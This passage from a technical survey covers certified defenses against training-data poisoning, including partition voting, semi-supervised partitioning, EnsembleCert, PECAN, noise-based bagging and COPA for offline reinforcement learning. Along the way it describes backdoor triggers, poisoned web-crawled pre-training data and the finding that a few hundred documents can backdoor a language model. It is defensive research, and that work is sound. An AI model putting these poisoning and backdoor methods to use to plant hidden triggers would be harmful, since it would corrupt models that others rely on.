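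Taking the majority of all tosses is a partition vote with one toss per partition. Each toss acts as a model that is right only 51% of the time, but a 2% lead among a million votes gives a radius of about 10,000. If the defender instead used 240 partitions of 4,100 tosses, each model would be right 90% of the time, but the radius would be only about 96. The number of samples needed for a reliable model can therefore be a poor guide to the best partition size.

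Wang and colleagues' proof for classes that follow bell curves also gives only a lower bound on *n*, and here no simple learner closes the gap between that bound and the true *n*. When two class centres are almost equally far from the input, the true *n* is far above the bound, for the same statistical reason as with the coin.

The limit can exceed the conjectured one even without label noise. Gao and colleagues study rules that divide a *d*-dimensional sphere in half, with inputs spread evenly over it and no label errors. Learning such a rule takes on the order of *d* clean samples, so the conjecture would put the limit near *N*/*d*. They prove that learning remains possible as long as the number of replaced samples is small compared with *N*/√*d*. In 10,000 dimensions, *N*/√*d* is 100 times *N*/*d*.

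## Base learners that need less data

The certified radius is roughly half the winner's lead in votes, so for a given percentage lead it grows in proportion to the number of partitions. If a better base learner achieves the same percentage lead with half as many samples, the defender can use twice as many partitions and roughly double the radius. In the fifty-vote example, each model trained on about 1,000 photographs, and cat led dog by 64% to 22%. A learner that voted the same way after 500 photographs would allow 100 partitions, giving 64 votes to 22 and a radius of 21 instead of 10. One that needed only 200 photographs would allow 250 partitions, giving 160 votes to 55 and a radius of 52.

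The theorem holds for any deterministic base learner, so switching to a more data-efficient one requires no new proof. If the lethal dose conjecture is true, this is also the main remaining way to increase the certified radius by a large factor. But a learner trained on fewer samples has to get the missing information from another source, and the certificate holds only if the attacker can't tamper with that source.

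### Trusted images and untrusted labels

In a label-flipping attack, the images themselves are trustworthy. A company might photograph its own products, for example, and pay strangers online to label them. For this case, Levine and Feizi developed semi-supervised deep partition aggregation, in which every base model can learn from all the images but only from the labels in its own partition:

1. Sort the training images by their pixel values and number them in that order.
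2. Divide each image's number by *k*, and put its label in the partition whose number equals the remainder.
3. Train one feature extractor on all the images, without any labels.
4. For each partition, train a classifier on the extracted features and that partition's labels.
5. Let the *k* classifiers vote.

Flipping a label changes neither the order of the images nor the features, so it affects exactly one model. The formula for the radius is unchanged, but the radius is now measured in flipped labels.

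Many semi-supervised methods mix labeled and unlabeled images throughout training, so the defender would have to process the whole dataset once per model. Levine and Feizi chose methods that learn from the unlabeled images before using any labels, so all the models can share the result. For CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, they used SimCLR, which trains a network to match two distorted versions of the same image. They then fitted a linear classifier for each partition. For MNIST, they used RotNet, which learns features by predicting how far an image is rotated.

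| Dataset | *k* | Base model accuracy | Ensemble accuracy | Median radius in flipped labels | Median radius without shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 89.06% | 90.89% | 25 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 86.25% | 90.33% | 124 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 75.83% | 89.02% | 392 | none |
| GTSRB | 100 | 94.96% | 96.76% | 50 | 4 |
| GTSRB | 400 | 83.60% | 95.80% | 176 | not tested |
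| MNIST | 3,000 | 57.65% | 93.90% | 645 | 509 |

The last column also applies to flipped labels, because the pixel-sum hash keeps a relabeled image in its partition.

With 1,000 partitions, each CIFAR-10 model gets 50 labels, or five per class. A model trained on those 50 images alone is 23% accurate. Using features learned from all 50,000 images raises accuracy to 76%, and predictions for half the test images are certified to withstand 392 flipped labels. With these shared features, the certified radius rises almost in proportion to the number of partitions, *k*, instead of falling. The gain is smaller on MNIST because its models need fewer examples.

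Rosenfeld and colleagues' random flipping also used SimCLR features on CIFAR-10, but its median radius was only 175. The difference therefore comes mostly from how the two defenses use the labels.

Models that share features tend to share errors. With 50 partitions, voting raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by less than two percentage points. Most of the 9% of images still misclassified must be ones that the features represent badly, and another set of labels would not help with those.

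The method also works on other kinds of data. On Cora-ML, a network of scientific papers linked by citations, Gosch and colleagues found that an ensemble of 100 plain partitions was only slightly more than 20% accurate. Semi-supervised partitioning restored accuracy to between 70% and 80%. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* also enlarges label-flip certificates, but by examining the base models themselves.

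### One label per model

Levine and Feizi tested the extreme case, one label per model, on distinguishing handwritten ones from sevens. They grouped the 13,007 training images into two clusters by similarity, without using labels, and gave each of 13,007 models the label of one image. If that image is a seven, the model classifies everything in the image's cluster as a seven and everything in the other cluster as a one.

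Each model therefore votes on which cluster is which, and nothing beyond the clusters needs training. The ensemble was right on 95.5% of the test images, and every one of those predictions withstood 5,952 flipped labels, or 45.8% of the training set. That is close to the theoretical maximum, since an attacker who controls half the labels can always tie the vote. On the same task, Rosenfeld and colleagues had at best certified less than 70% of the test images, against up to 2,000 flips.

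All 13,007 models depend on the same two clusters, so they make the same errors. The vote gives the wrong label to the 4.5% of test images in the wrong cluster, with the same large radius.

### Why the images have to be clean

The semi-supervised certificate does not hold if the attacker can also insert or alter images. A single new image changes the feature extractor's training data, which could change the features of every image and the votes of all *k* models. The CIFAR-10 ensemble that tolerates 392 flipped labels is therefore not certified against even one inserted image.

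Sorting is unsafe against this attacker too. A defender could replace it with a hash of each image, but the shared features would still be vulnerable. To use them safely, the defender has to learn them from data that this attacker can't poison.

### More varied distortions

Data augmentation needs no extra data. During training, the defender distorts each image in ways that should not change its label, such as shifting or tilting it, so that the network learns to ignore such differences. Wang and colleagues tested this with AutoAugment in their paper on the lethal dose conjecture. AutoAugment is a set of augmentation policies, each listing distortions with their strengths and probabilities. An automated search found each policy by trying many combinations on a dataset.

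On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues tried the policies for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On GTSRB, they used one designed for photographs of house numbers. They kept Levine and Feizi's network architecture and measured the accuracy of a single base model trained on between 1/500 and 1/50 of the training set. The augmented models matched the accuracy of the original ones with half as much data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third as much on GTSRB.

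They then increased *k* until the base models were about as accurate as those in the original ensembles, which had 50, 100 or 250 partitions for CIFAR-10 and 50 or 100 for GTSRB. At a similar certified fraction, the new ensembles tolerated attacks about twice as large on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as large on GTSRB. These gains are about what the formula for the radius predicts, given how much less data the base learners need.

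Part of the improvement could come from longer training rather than augmentation. Wang and colleagues increased training from 200 passes over the data to 600 on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on GTSRB. They also lowered the initial learning rate from 0.1 to 0.005 and cut the batch size from 128 to 16. They did not report results for the original augmentation with these new settings.

The search that produced the CIFAR-10 policy used CIFAR-10 training images, so a poisoned image could in principle have changed the policy and, through it, every base model. The certificate is therefore strictly valid only for policies found on other data, but the ImageNet policy also roughly doubled the tolerated attack size.

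Image features computed by a fixed formula do not have to be learned from data. Wang and colleagues noticed that a nearest-neighbour defense, which classifies an image by the labels of similar training images, tolerated far more poison on CIFAR-10 than deep partition aggregation when low clean accuracy was acceptable. That defense compared images by their histograms of oriented gradients, which record the directions of edges in each part of an image. They then used the same features in partition voting. Each base model took a majority vote among the images in its partition within a set distance of the test image, and abstained if there were none. The ensemble's certificates were about as large as those of the nearest-neighbour defense, which suggests that the features explained that defense's advantage.

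### Features from another dataset

A network pre-trained on separate data can supply much richer features, and poisoning the defender's training set doesn't change them. In 2020, Jia and colleagues used such a network to allow smaller subsamples in bagging on CIFAR-10. Since then, pre-trained networks have made voting possible with very little data.

In 2025, Lai and colleagues tested certified classifiers on tasks with five classes and only ten training images per class. All the classifiers used features from CLIP, a network that learned to match images with their captions. Deep partition aggregation split the 50 training images among its base models. FCert measures how far the test image's features are from those of each class's examples, discards the largest and smallest distances, and averages the rest. A few poisoned examples therefore can't shift the average far. Lai and colleagues'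 own method, LeFCert, adds CLIP's representation of the class name, which the attacker can't change.

| Dataset | Partition voting, clean / 3 poisoned | FCert, clean / 3 poisoned | LeFCert, clean / 3 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS (small photographs) | 88% / 60% | 88% / 72% | 98% / 96% |
| Tiered-ImageNet (larger photographs) | 88% / 66% | 92% / 70% | 98% / 92% |
| CUB-200-2011 (bird species) | 94% / 66% | 96% / 66% | 96% / 84% |

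Each figure comes from 50 test images, so a single image changes it by two percentage points. Partition voting did about as well as FCert on the bird photographs and somewhat worse on the others. Most of LeFCert's advantage comes from the class names, which are another source of information that the attacker cannot alter.

None of these three methods certified anything against five poisoned images. Partition voting failed because 50 images are enough for only ten models if each needs at least one example of every class, and five corrupted models can tie the vote.

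In 2026, Ghitu and Wicker had far more data for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a pre-trained model to a task. They split 50,000 examples into 500 partitions of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on each to choose the right software tool for a user's request. Accuracy was 67%, compared with 40% without fine-tuning. The median radius against attacks that try to trigger a different valid tool call was 249, out of a maximum of 250.

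The examples covered 150 tools, so no partition of 100 examples can have included all of them. The base models must have relied heavily on pre-training, which helps explain why they agreed so often. Their agreement doesn't show that they were accurate, because a base learner that ignored its examples entirely would always produce a unanimous vote and the maximum radius, even when its predictions were wrong.

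### When the pre-training data is poisoned

These certificates assume the pre-trained network is clean. Lai and colleagues consider an attacker who can poison only the 50 task-specific images, and Ghitu and Wicker's certificates cover only the data used after pre-training.

That assumption is doubtful for networks trained on web data. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) notes that CLIP's training data often comes from web crawls, where attackers can insert malicious image-caption pairs. It proposes re-matching images with captions during pre-training to break the associations the attacker wants, but the method has no certificate. Ghitu and Wicker cite experiments in which corrupting 0.01% of the data was enough to plant a backdoor. Carlini and colleagues' attacker could have bought the same share of LAION-400M for $60.

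The theorem holds even if the pre-trained network has a backdoor. It only guarantees that a limited number of changes to the fine-tuning data can't change the prediction if the network stays the same. But every base model starts from that network, so the backdoor can make all of them vote for the attacker's class. The attacker's chosen prediction would then have the largest possible certified radius.

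A defender who trusts the supplier of the pre-trained network but not the providers of the fine-tuning data still gets a useful guarantee, as long as the two data sources are separate. If an attacker's web page entered both the pre-training crawl and the fine-tuning set, it may have influenced every model, so it can't be counted as one poisoned sample in one partition.

### The cost of many models

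Training many models can take little time when they share most of their work. Levine and Feizi's 1,000 classifiers for CIFAR-10 took about five and a half hours to train on one GPU, not counting the feature extractor. Ghitu and Wicker needed less than two hours to train 500 copies of their language model because they used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Rose and Oprea, who trained thousands of networks for bagging, suggest that future methods replace training with closed-form solutions where possible.

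Using the ensemble is often the greater burden. On a single GPU, Ghitu and Wicker's 500 models took 150 seconds to produce a response that one model produced in 0.3 seconds. Running all the models at once on enough GPUs would remove the delay without reducing the total computation.

They also tried fine-tuning only the last three of the model's 16 layers. The first 13 are then identical in every copy, so the ensemble can run them only once per input. This made responses about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median radius to 163.

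Another solution is to use smaller base models. Most experiments with partition voting gave each base model the same architecture a defender would use for the whole dataset. In their 2023 ImageNet study, Wang and Feizi instead divided the width of each network by √*k*, which keeps the total computation in most layers the same as for one full-width network.

A few layers don't follow this rule. The final layer computes a score for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and its computation falls only in proportion to the width, so *k* narrow networks together need √*k* times as much computation for this layer as one wide network. This helps explain why the ensembles classified images more slowly, with 16 models taking up to eight times as long as the single network, depending on the batch size. The slowdown should be smaller on tasks with fewer classes.

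### Choosing *k* with one trial model

Wang and Feizi's accuracy figures show how quickly even 1.28 million images become too few for a hard task. The figures measure how often the correct class was the first choice and how often it was among the top 100. Placing it in the top 100 is much easier, so it needs less data.

| Models | First choice, ensemble | First choice, one base model | Top 100, ensemble | Top 100, one base model |
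|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.53% | 52.53% | 97.03% | 97.03% |
| 3 | 35.92% | 32.88% | 92.70% | 90.92% |
| 4 | 32.06% | 24.02% | 91.95% | 85.71% |
| 9 | 23.57% | 15.40% | 86.85% | 77.33% |
| 16 | 18.29% | 10.93% | 83.17% | 72.27% |

Splitting the data caused nearly all of the loss in accuracy. Top-1 accuracy fell by 20.5 percentage points when four networks, each half as wide and trained on part of the data, replaced a single network. A single half-width network trained on all the data lost only 1.8 points.

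When the ensemble was accurate, its base models were nearly as accurate on their own. Wang and Feizi use this as evidence that the largest usable *k* can be estimated from how much data one model needs. A defender can find this out by training a few single models on small fractions of the dataset. Training one such model on 1/16 of ImageNet took about 12 minutes.

This estimate is deliberately conservative, sometimes far too much so. On MNIST, models that were wrong half the time formed an ensemble with 93% accuracy. In the semi-supervised experiment on CIFAR-10, voting raised accuracy from 76% to 89%. The estimate is most useful for tasks where the base models fail on the same inputs. It covers only clean accuracy, and a certificate also requires a clear lead in the vote.

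The ImageNet ensembles had sixteen models, so they could guarantee a prediction against at most eight insertions or removals in a dataset of more than a million images.

### Attacks larger than the certificate

Real attacks on these ensembles needed far more poison than the certificates guarantee against. Wang and Feizi planted a backdoor by adding a black square, either 16 by 16 pixels or a single pixel, to the centre of randomly chosen training images and changing their labels to class 0. They then put the same square on every validation image and counted how many the classifier assigned to class 0.

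| Square | Poisoned images | Success, single model | Success, 4 models | Success, 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 32 | 70.27% | 56.86% | 22.51% |
| 16 × 16 | 64 | 85.22% | 78.34% | 56.71% |
| 16 × 16 | 128 | 95.04% | 92.21% | 83.50% |
| 16 × 16 | 384 | 98.27% | 96.45% | 97.25% |
| 1 × 1 | 1,281 | 67.36% | 4.48% | 0.35% |
| 1 × 1 | 3,843 | 80.89% | 66.90% | 2.13% |

Part of the explanation is that the proof assumes one poisoned sample can control a base model, while a real attack usually needs several. This alone does not explain why an ensemble resists poisoning better than a single model. With 3,843 poisoned images split across 16 partitions, each base model trains on about 240 of them, so the poisoned share of its data is about the same as for a single model trained on everything.

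Wang and Feizi attribute the difference to what they call poisoning overfitting. The attack succeeds less often when the training set shrinks but the poisoned share stays the same. When there are only a few poisoned examples, a model can memorize them without learning the general rule that a black square means class 0. If attack success depended only on the poisoned share, splitting the data would give no protection beyond the certificate.

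The size of the benefit varies with the attack. With the large square as the trigger, the attack reached 70% success against a single model at 32 poisoned images and against the 16-model ensemble at somewhere between 64 and 128, so the ensemble required only two to four times as much poison. The single-pixel trigger is harder to learn, and the same ensemble resisted it at three times the amount that had compromised the single model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* found that about 250 documents can backdoor a language model, however large its dataset. In the extreme case where every base model likewise needed a fixed number of poisoned samples, an attacker would need 16 times as many to corrupt all 16.

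Wang and Feizi cite an earlier benchmark by Baracaldo and colleagues in which deep partition aggregation and finite aggregation also did well against several published attacks, including some that left the labels correct. However, the ImageNet tests placed the poison at random. With large squares on 128 images, each of the 16 models trained on only about eight poisoned images, and the attack usually succeeded. An attacker who knew about the defense and its hash could do better by concentrating the poison in a few partitions. Since weak models scatter their votes over 1,000 classes, a few votes for class 0 might be enough for it to win. Wang and Feizi used a hash with random weights, which makes such targeting harder if the weights stay secret. They suggest that future attacks could be designed to avoid poisoning overfitting.

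## Certifying the base models as well as the vote

The certificates described so far assume that an attacker controls a base model's vote once a single poisoned sample reaches its training data. Real attacks usually need more poisoned samples, as Wang and Feizi's backdoor tests on ImageNet showed. A defender who can prove how much poisoning each model withstands can therefore certify a larger radius from the same votes. Proofs about individual models can also cover a trigger in the test input, which vote counts alone cannot.

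### Counting flips model by model

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* certifies both the base models and the vote against flipped labels. Its method, EnsembleCert, starts with a table for each test image. For every base model and class, the table gives the smallest number of labels an attacker must flip in that model's partition to make the model vote for that class. The defender then finds the smallest set of flips that changes the ensemble's prediction, and the certified radius is one less than the number of flips in that set.

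Suppose five models vote on a photograph, with three possible classes. Cat wins ties against dog and frog, and dog wins ties against frog.

| Model | Vote | Flips needed for a dog vote | Flips needed for a frog vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | 9 | 14 |
| 2 | cat | 12 | 4 |
| 3 | cat | 15 | 11 |
| 4 | dog | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | frog | 8 | 0 |

Cat has three votes and each rival has one, so the standard certificate covers one flip. To make dog overtake cat, the attacker has to reduce cat's two-vote lead by at least three. Switching a cat vote to dog reduces the lead by two, while switching a cat vote to frog, or a frog vote to dog, reduces it by one.

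| Attack | Reduction in cat's lead over dog | Flips |
|---|---|---|
| Models 1 and 2 switch to dog | 4 | 21 |
| Models 1 and 5 switch to dog | 3 | 17 |
| Model 1 switches to dog, model 2 to frog | 3 | 13 |

The last attack needs the fewest flips. It leaves cat with one vote and its rivals with two each, and dog wins the tie. Frog can't overtake cat with fewer than 13 flips either, so the certified radius is 12 instead of 1.

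Finding the combination that reaches a required total with the fewest flips is a knapsack problem. Each model has at most three options: keep its vote, switch to the rival, or switch to whichever class takes the fewest flips. Trying every combination would take exponential time, but for each rival, a standard algorithm solves this version in time proportional to the square of the number of models.

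The defender only has to check when some class overtakes cat. A new winner must also beat every other class, but if an attack moves dog ahead of cat and frog ends up ahead of dog, the prediction has still changed.

Many certificates for single models give only the number of flips that could change a vote to any other class. The defender can use that number for every class and still get a valid radius. In the example, the counts would be 9, 4, 11, 10 and 8, and the radius would fall only from 12 to 11.

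### Exact counts for very wide networks

Flip counts are hard to compute because changing a label changes the trained model, and retraining for every combination of flips is infeasible. The exact certificate from Sabanayagam and colleagues handles only a few hundred training samples. EnsembleCert gets its counts from a faster method, ScaLabelCert, which applies to extremely wide networks.

ScaLabelCert relies on the neural tangent kernel, whose value *Q*(*i*, *j*) measures how strongly a training step on input *i* moves the network's output on input *j*. In the limit of infinite width, training the network is equivalent to fitting a support vector machine or a kernel regression, depending on the loss function, with *Q* as the measure of similarity.

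With two classes, written as labels *y*ᵢ of +1 and −1, the support vector machine's prediction for a test image *t* is the sign of

∑ᵢ *α*ᵢ *y*ᵢ *Q*(*t*, *i*).

Training chooses each weight *α*ᵢ between 0 and a limit *C*, and the weights normally depend on the labels. ScaLabelCert sets *C* so low that

*C* × maxᵢ ∑ⱼ |*Q*(*i*, *j*)| ≤ 1.

Raising any weight then never worsens the training objective, whatever the labels are, so every weight ends up at *C*. The prediction becomes a vote among the training labels, each weighted by its image's similarity to the test image.

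An attacker's best strategy is then to flip the labels that contribute most to the prediction, starting with the largest. If five labels contribute 5, 4, 3, 1 and −1, their sum is 12. Flipping the first reduces the sum to 2, and also flipping the second reduces it to −6, so the model withstands one flip. The same method works for kernel regression, which also predicts with a weighted sum of labels whose weights don't depend on the labels.

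With more than two classes, finding the exact number of flips needed to change a prediction to a particular class is NP-hard. ScaLabelCert instead computes a lower and an upper bound, which nearly coincided in the experiments, and the lower bound is enough for a valid certificate. For one model trained on all the data, the radius is exact with any number of classes, because the defender only needs to know the smallest number of flips that changes the prediction to any other class.

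Real networks have finite width, so the certificate is an approximation. With high probability, the difference between a network's output and the support vector machine's is at most on the order of ln(*w*)/√*w*, where *w* is the width of the narrowest layer. The networks in the experiments were also simple. The one for CIFAR-10 had a single hidden layer and no activation function, which makes it a linear classifier. It used SimCLR features learned from all the training images, so, as in semi-supervised partitioning, the certificate fails if the attacker can change even one image.

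### Ten partitions or a thousand

With ten partitions, the standard certificate can cover at most five flipped labels. On CIFAR-10, EnsembleCert certified a median of 219 flips with ten partitions. The same base learner with 1,000 partitions reached 173, so the smaller ensemble certified about 26.5% more flips with a hundredth of the models. On MNIST, the median was 356 with 12 partitions and 82 with 1,200.

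Both results come from kernel regression with strong regularization, a penalty that limits how much a few labels can influence the model. With weak regularization, flipping a few labels can change a base model's vote even when its partition is large, and using more partitions helps. On CIFAR-10, the median under weak regularization rose almost in proportion to the number of partitions.

The figure of 219 is lower than the median of 392 for Levine and Feizi's semi-supervised ensemble of 1,000 models. Levine and Feizi counted all test images, while *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* counts only those classified correctly, which makes its medians larger.

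The paper concludes that strong guarantees don't require very heavy partitioning, and its results for single models are the best evidence. One support vector machine trained on all of CIFAR-10 certified some images against 1,000 label flips, or 2% of the labels, while an ensemble of 1,000 models with the standard certificate can't certify any image against more than 500. On handwritten ones and sevens, a single kernel regression model had a certified fraction of nearly 80% at an attack size where the best ensemble's was zero.

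A simplified case suggests why splitting can hurt. Suppose *n* training labels have equal weight and all favour the predicted class. Overturning a single model trained on all of them takes about *n*/2 flips. If the defender splits the data, the attacker needs to flip only half the labels in half the partitions, or about *n*/4. This number hardly depends on *k* until the partitions become very small. In the CIFAR-10 experiments with support vector machines, the median likewise stayed roughly constant as *k* grew, until a single flip could change a base model. From that point on, EnsembleCert and the standard certificate give the same radius.

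The conclusion holds for label flips and for base learners that already resist them. EnsembleCert could in principle combine counts for other kinds of poisoning, but the paper describes efficient certificates for altered images as an open challenge. For inserted images and deep networks trained from scratch, a large radius still requires many partitions.

EnsembleCert also takes longer to certify a prediction than the standard certificate, which only requires counting votes. On CIFAR-10, its average time per image ranged from about five seconds with 50 partitions to almost two minutes with 500.

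### A trigger in the test input

A poisoned training sample reaches one base model, but a trigger in the test input reaches all of them and could in principle change every vote. The defender therefore needs a separate guarantee for each model.

*PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni, 2023) adds a certification step for the base models to deep partition aggregation. After training, the defender runs an existing certification method on each base model to try to prove that no permitted change to the input, such as altering up to three features, would change its vote. If the method can't prove this, the defender assumes that the trigger controls that model's vote.

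Let *N*₁ be the number of certified votes for the winner *c*, *N*₂ the number of certified votes for a rival *c*′, and *N*₃ the number of uncertified votes for any class. The radius against that rival is

⌊ ( *N*₁ − *N*₂ − *N*₃ − **1**(*c*′ < *c*) ) / 2 ⌋.

In the worst case, the trigger turns all *N*₃ uncertified votes into votes for the rival, and each poisoned sample switches one more vote from the winner to the rival. In the fifty-vote example, suppose the method certifies 28 of the 32 cat votes, 9 of the 11 dog votes and 5 of the remaining 7. That leaves 8 uncertified votes, so the radius against dog falls from 10 to 5. If the expression is negative, the defender has no guarantee even with clean training data.

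Zhang and colleagues apply the formula only to the runner-up in the overall vote, which can overstate the radius when there are more than two classes. Suppose cat has 29 certified votes, dog has 11 uncertified votes and frog has 10 certified votes. The formula gives a radius of 9 for dog but only 4 for frog, because the trigger could turn all 11 dog votes into frog votes. A defender should therefore apply the formula to every rival class and use the smallest result.

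Like the standard certificate, this one also works in reverse. A defender with a poisoned training set and an input that already contains the trigger can prove that the prediction would have been the same with clean data and a clean input, provided both changes are within the limits.

### Tests on images and malware

Zhang and colleagues tested the defense against actual backdoor attacks. In the image tests, the attacker added patches to 0.2% of the training images without changing their labels. The malware test used EMBER, a dataset of 600,000 training programs, each described by 2,351 features. The attacker picked 0.1% of the programs, all harmless, altered three features in each, and then gave malware the same three values so that it would pass as harmless.

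The ensembles abstained when the certified radius was smaller than the size of the attack. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on test inputs with triggers and how often the ensembles still answered correctly. They abstained on the rest.

| Task | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, partition voting | Attack success, PECAN | Correct, partition voting | Correct, PECAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
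| CIFAR-10, two classes | 95.54% | 6.21% | 0.87% | 24.60% | 22.86% |
| MNIST | 84.93% | 0.46% | 0.46% | 80.93% | 80.93% |
| EMBER malware | 67.16% | 33.91% | 2.19% | 41.89% | 29.46% |

On MNIST, the best setting of PECAN was equivalent to plain partition voting, so that test shows no benefit from certifying the models. The malware test shows the largest benefit, but PECAN abstained on 68% of the malware with triggers. It also abstained on 56% of clean test programs and classified 42% correctly, while an undefended network classified 98% correctly.

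The attack size explains much of this. Altering 600 programs produces a symmetric difference of 1,200. With 3,000 partitions, the winner therefore needs a lead of at least 2,400 votes, or 80% of the total, after the defender counts every uncertified vote for the rival.

Abstaining also accounts for more than a third of the reduction in attack success on malware. When Zhang and colleagues made the same ensemble answer every time, the attack succeeded on 25.47% of the malware. It succeeded on 28.74% against the best of five uncertified defenses, a filter that removes outliers from the training data. PECAN therefore suits systems that can pass uncertain cases to a person, but an attacker may be able to overload such a system by making PECAN abstain.

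Certifying larger networks takes far more computation. With one of the stronger certification methods, Zhang and colleagues needed 42 minutes to certify one small photograph for an ensemble of 100 deep networks.

### Splitting the features

The defense in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks* needs no separate certificate for the trigger, because each model uses the same small group of features in training and at test time. If the attacker changes only the same three features in the training samples and the test input, the changes affect at most three models.

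This suits the malware attack well. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the attack succeeded only 0.72% of the time against feature partitioning, which also classified 34% of the malware correctly, against PECAN's 29%. When they used three different triggers of three features each, feature partitioning had to allow for more altered features and split the features into 23 groups instead of 8. It then classified only 13% of the malware correctly, compared with 37% for PECAN.

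The approach fails against large patches on images. To make the ensemble withstand them, each model had to be limited to only 4 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image or 14 of an MNIST digit, and the ensemble then abstained on every image. Zhang and colleagues also note that feature partitioning doesn't cover inserted samples, removed samples or changed labels.

### Hiding the trigger with noise

Rose and Oprea extend bagging to defend against triggers by adding random noise to the test input and the images in each subsample. Their certificate uses *f*-divergences, which measure how much two probability distributions differ. If an attack barely changes the distribution of the randomized data, it can't change the vote much.

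Suppose a subsample contains *s* altered images, each moved by a Euclidean distance of at most *ε*, and the trigger moves the test input by at most *δ*. The total distance between what the model sees with and without the attack is then at most

√(*sε*² + *δ*²).

For Gaussian noise, the divergence depends only on this distance divided by the noise's standard deviation. The defender averages the divergence over the possible values of *s*. Usually *s* is small because each subsample contains little of the training data. The trigger adds one more term under the square root.

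Rose and Oprea tested their defense on images of the digits 1 and 7. It certified over 45% of the test images when the attacker could alter 2% of the training images, as well as the test image, changing each by a distance of at most 1. An earlier defense, which added noise to the whole training set without subsampling, gave no useful guarantee when the attacker could alter more than 0.5% of the training set.

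The noise has to grow with the size of the trigger, so this method can't cover a large patch without ruining accuracy. PECAN can cover large patches if the base models and the certification method suit them. It also covers attackers who insert or remove samples, which Rose and Oprea's threat model doesn't allow.

### Certifying one model's whole training run

A defender can also try to certify an ordinary model without voting. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* keeps an interval for each parameter throughout a neural network's training, containing every value an attacker could have caused. At each training step, the method bounds how far each sample in the batch could push the parameters, assumes the worst for the *n* most influential samples, and widens the intervals accordingly. If every network within the final intervals gives the same prediction, that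 prediction is certified.

The defender has to change the training procedure only if the attacker can add arbitrary samples. The defender must then clip each sample's contribution to a training step, because a sample's effect would otherwise be unlimited. The method typically takes less than twice as long as normal training, and it can also bound the effect of a trigger.

The limit *n* applies to each batch instead of the whole dataset, so attack sizes are hard to compare with those in earlier sections. A guarantee for *n* poisoned samples per batch also covers *n* in the whole dataset, but the proof counts those samples again at every training step. It also assumes the worst case for each parameter separately, although no single attack could cause them all at once. The intervals therefore widen quickly in deep networks and long training runs, and the guarantees are weaker with many classes.

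The strongest results come from short training runs with large batches. One experiment fine-tuned the last layer of a network that separates normal from abnormal retinal scans, with 6,000 images per batch and up to 10% of them poisoned. When the attacker could only flip labels, the guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original network's until about 600 labels per batch were wrong. Triggers were much harder to withstand. Even without poisoned training data, changing each pixel of the test image by 0.009 brought the guaranteed accuracy below 50%.

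On MNIST with flipped labels, the method never certified more images than deep partition aggregation with 3,000 models, though it needs only one model. A defender can combine the two approaches by using the parameter intervals to compute flip counts for EnsembleCert. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* did this for ordinary linear networks of finite width on CIFAR-10 and certified substantially more images than the vote alone. The defender has to repeat the interval analysis for each possible number of flips, and this computation limited the experiment to a small number of partitions.

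## Offline reinforcement learning: certified actions and rewards

In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns how to act from recordings of earlier behaviour, such as logged games or car journeys, without trying actions itself. An attacker who supplies some of the recordings can corrupt what the program learns.

Each recording, called a trajectory, lists the states, actions and rewards of one complete run. The program learns a policy, a rule that picks an action in every state. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents an improved attack and concludes from its success that current learning algorithms are still fragile.

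*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) adapted deep partition aggregation to offline reinforcement learning. The defender hashes the trajectories into *k* partitions and trains one policy on each. In every state the policies vote, and the agent takes the action with the most votes.

### Why whole trajectories

A video game trajectory can have 2,000 steps. If the defender hashed each step separately, one poisoned trajectory could reach every partition and corrupt every policy. COPA therefore hashes each trajectory as a whole and assigns it to a single partition. For games, the hash is the sum of all pixel values in the trajectory's frames.

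The trajectory is also the natural unit when an attacker interferes during data recording, because changing one action leads to different states and may change the rest of the trajectory.

Altering a trajectory counts as two changes, just as altering an image does, even if the attacker edits only one step. Editing one step in each of 13 trajectories therefore counts as 26 changes, which is more than a vote of 50 policies can ever certify.

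### Two guarantees

Under the action guarantee, the agent would choose the same action in a given state even if an attacker had made up to *r* changes to the training set. This follows directly from the vote theorem for disjoint partitions. Wu and colleagues give braking for pedestrians as a case where a single action is critical. The guarantee applies only if the agent reaches that state, and a poisoned policy may lead it to a different one.

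The reward guarantee is a lower bound on the total reward over a whole run. The bound is harder to prove because one changed action leads to states that the agent would otherwise never visit, where the policies may select different actions from one another.

Suppose nine policies steer a delivery robot through two junctions.

| Junction | How the robot gets there | Votes for left | Votes for right | Changes needed to reverse the vote |
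|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Start | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| B | Left at A | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| C | Right at A | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The robot earns 10 for going left twice, 6 for left then right, 7 for right then left, and nothing for going right twice. Without poisoning, it goes left at A and B and earns 10. Two poisoned trajectories can't change either vote, so the reward is still 10. With three, the attacker can send the robot right at A, which takes it to C. The attacker can also change the vote at C from left to right, so the guaranteed reward drops to 0.

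The certified radii along the robot's normal route are 2 and 3. They show how much poisoning the robot can tolerate and still earn the full reward, but not how much reward it could lose with more poisoning, because C isn't on the route.

### Searching the possible futures

COPA's search starts with the agent's run without poisoning. At each state, it computes the smallest attack that would make another action possible. It then raises the attack size to the next of these values, follows the new actions to the states they lead to, and repeats the process there. The lowest total reward among the runs found so far is the bound for that attack size.

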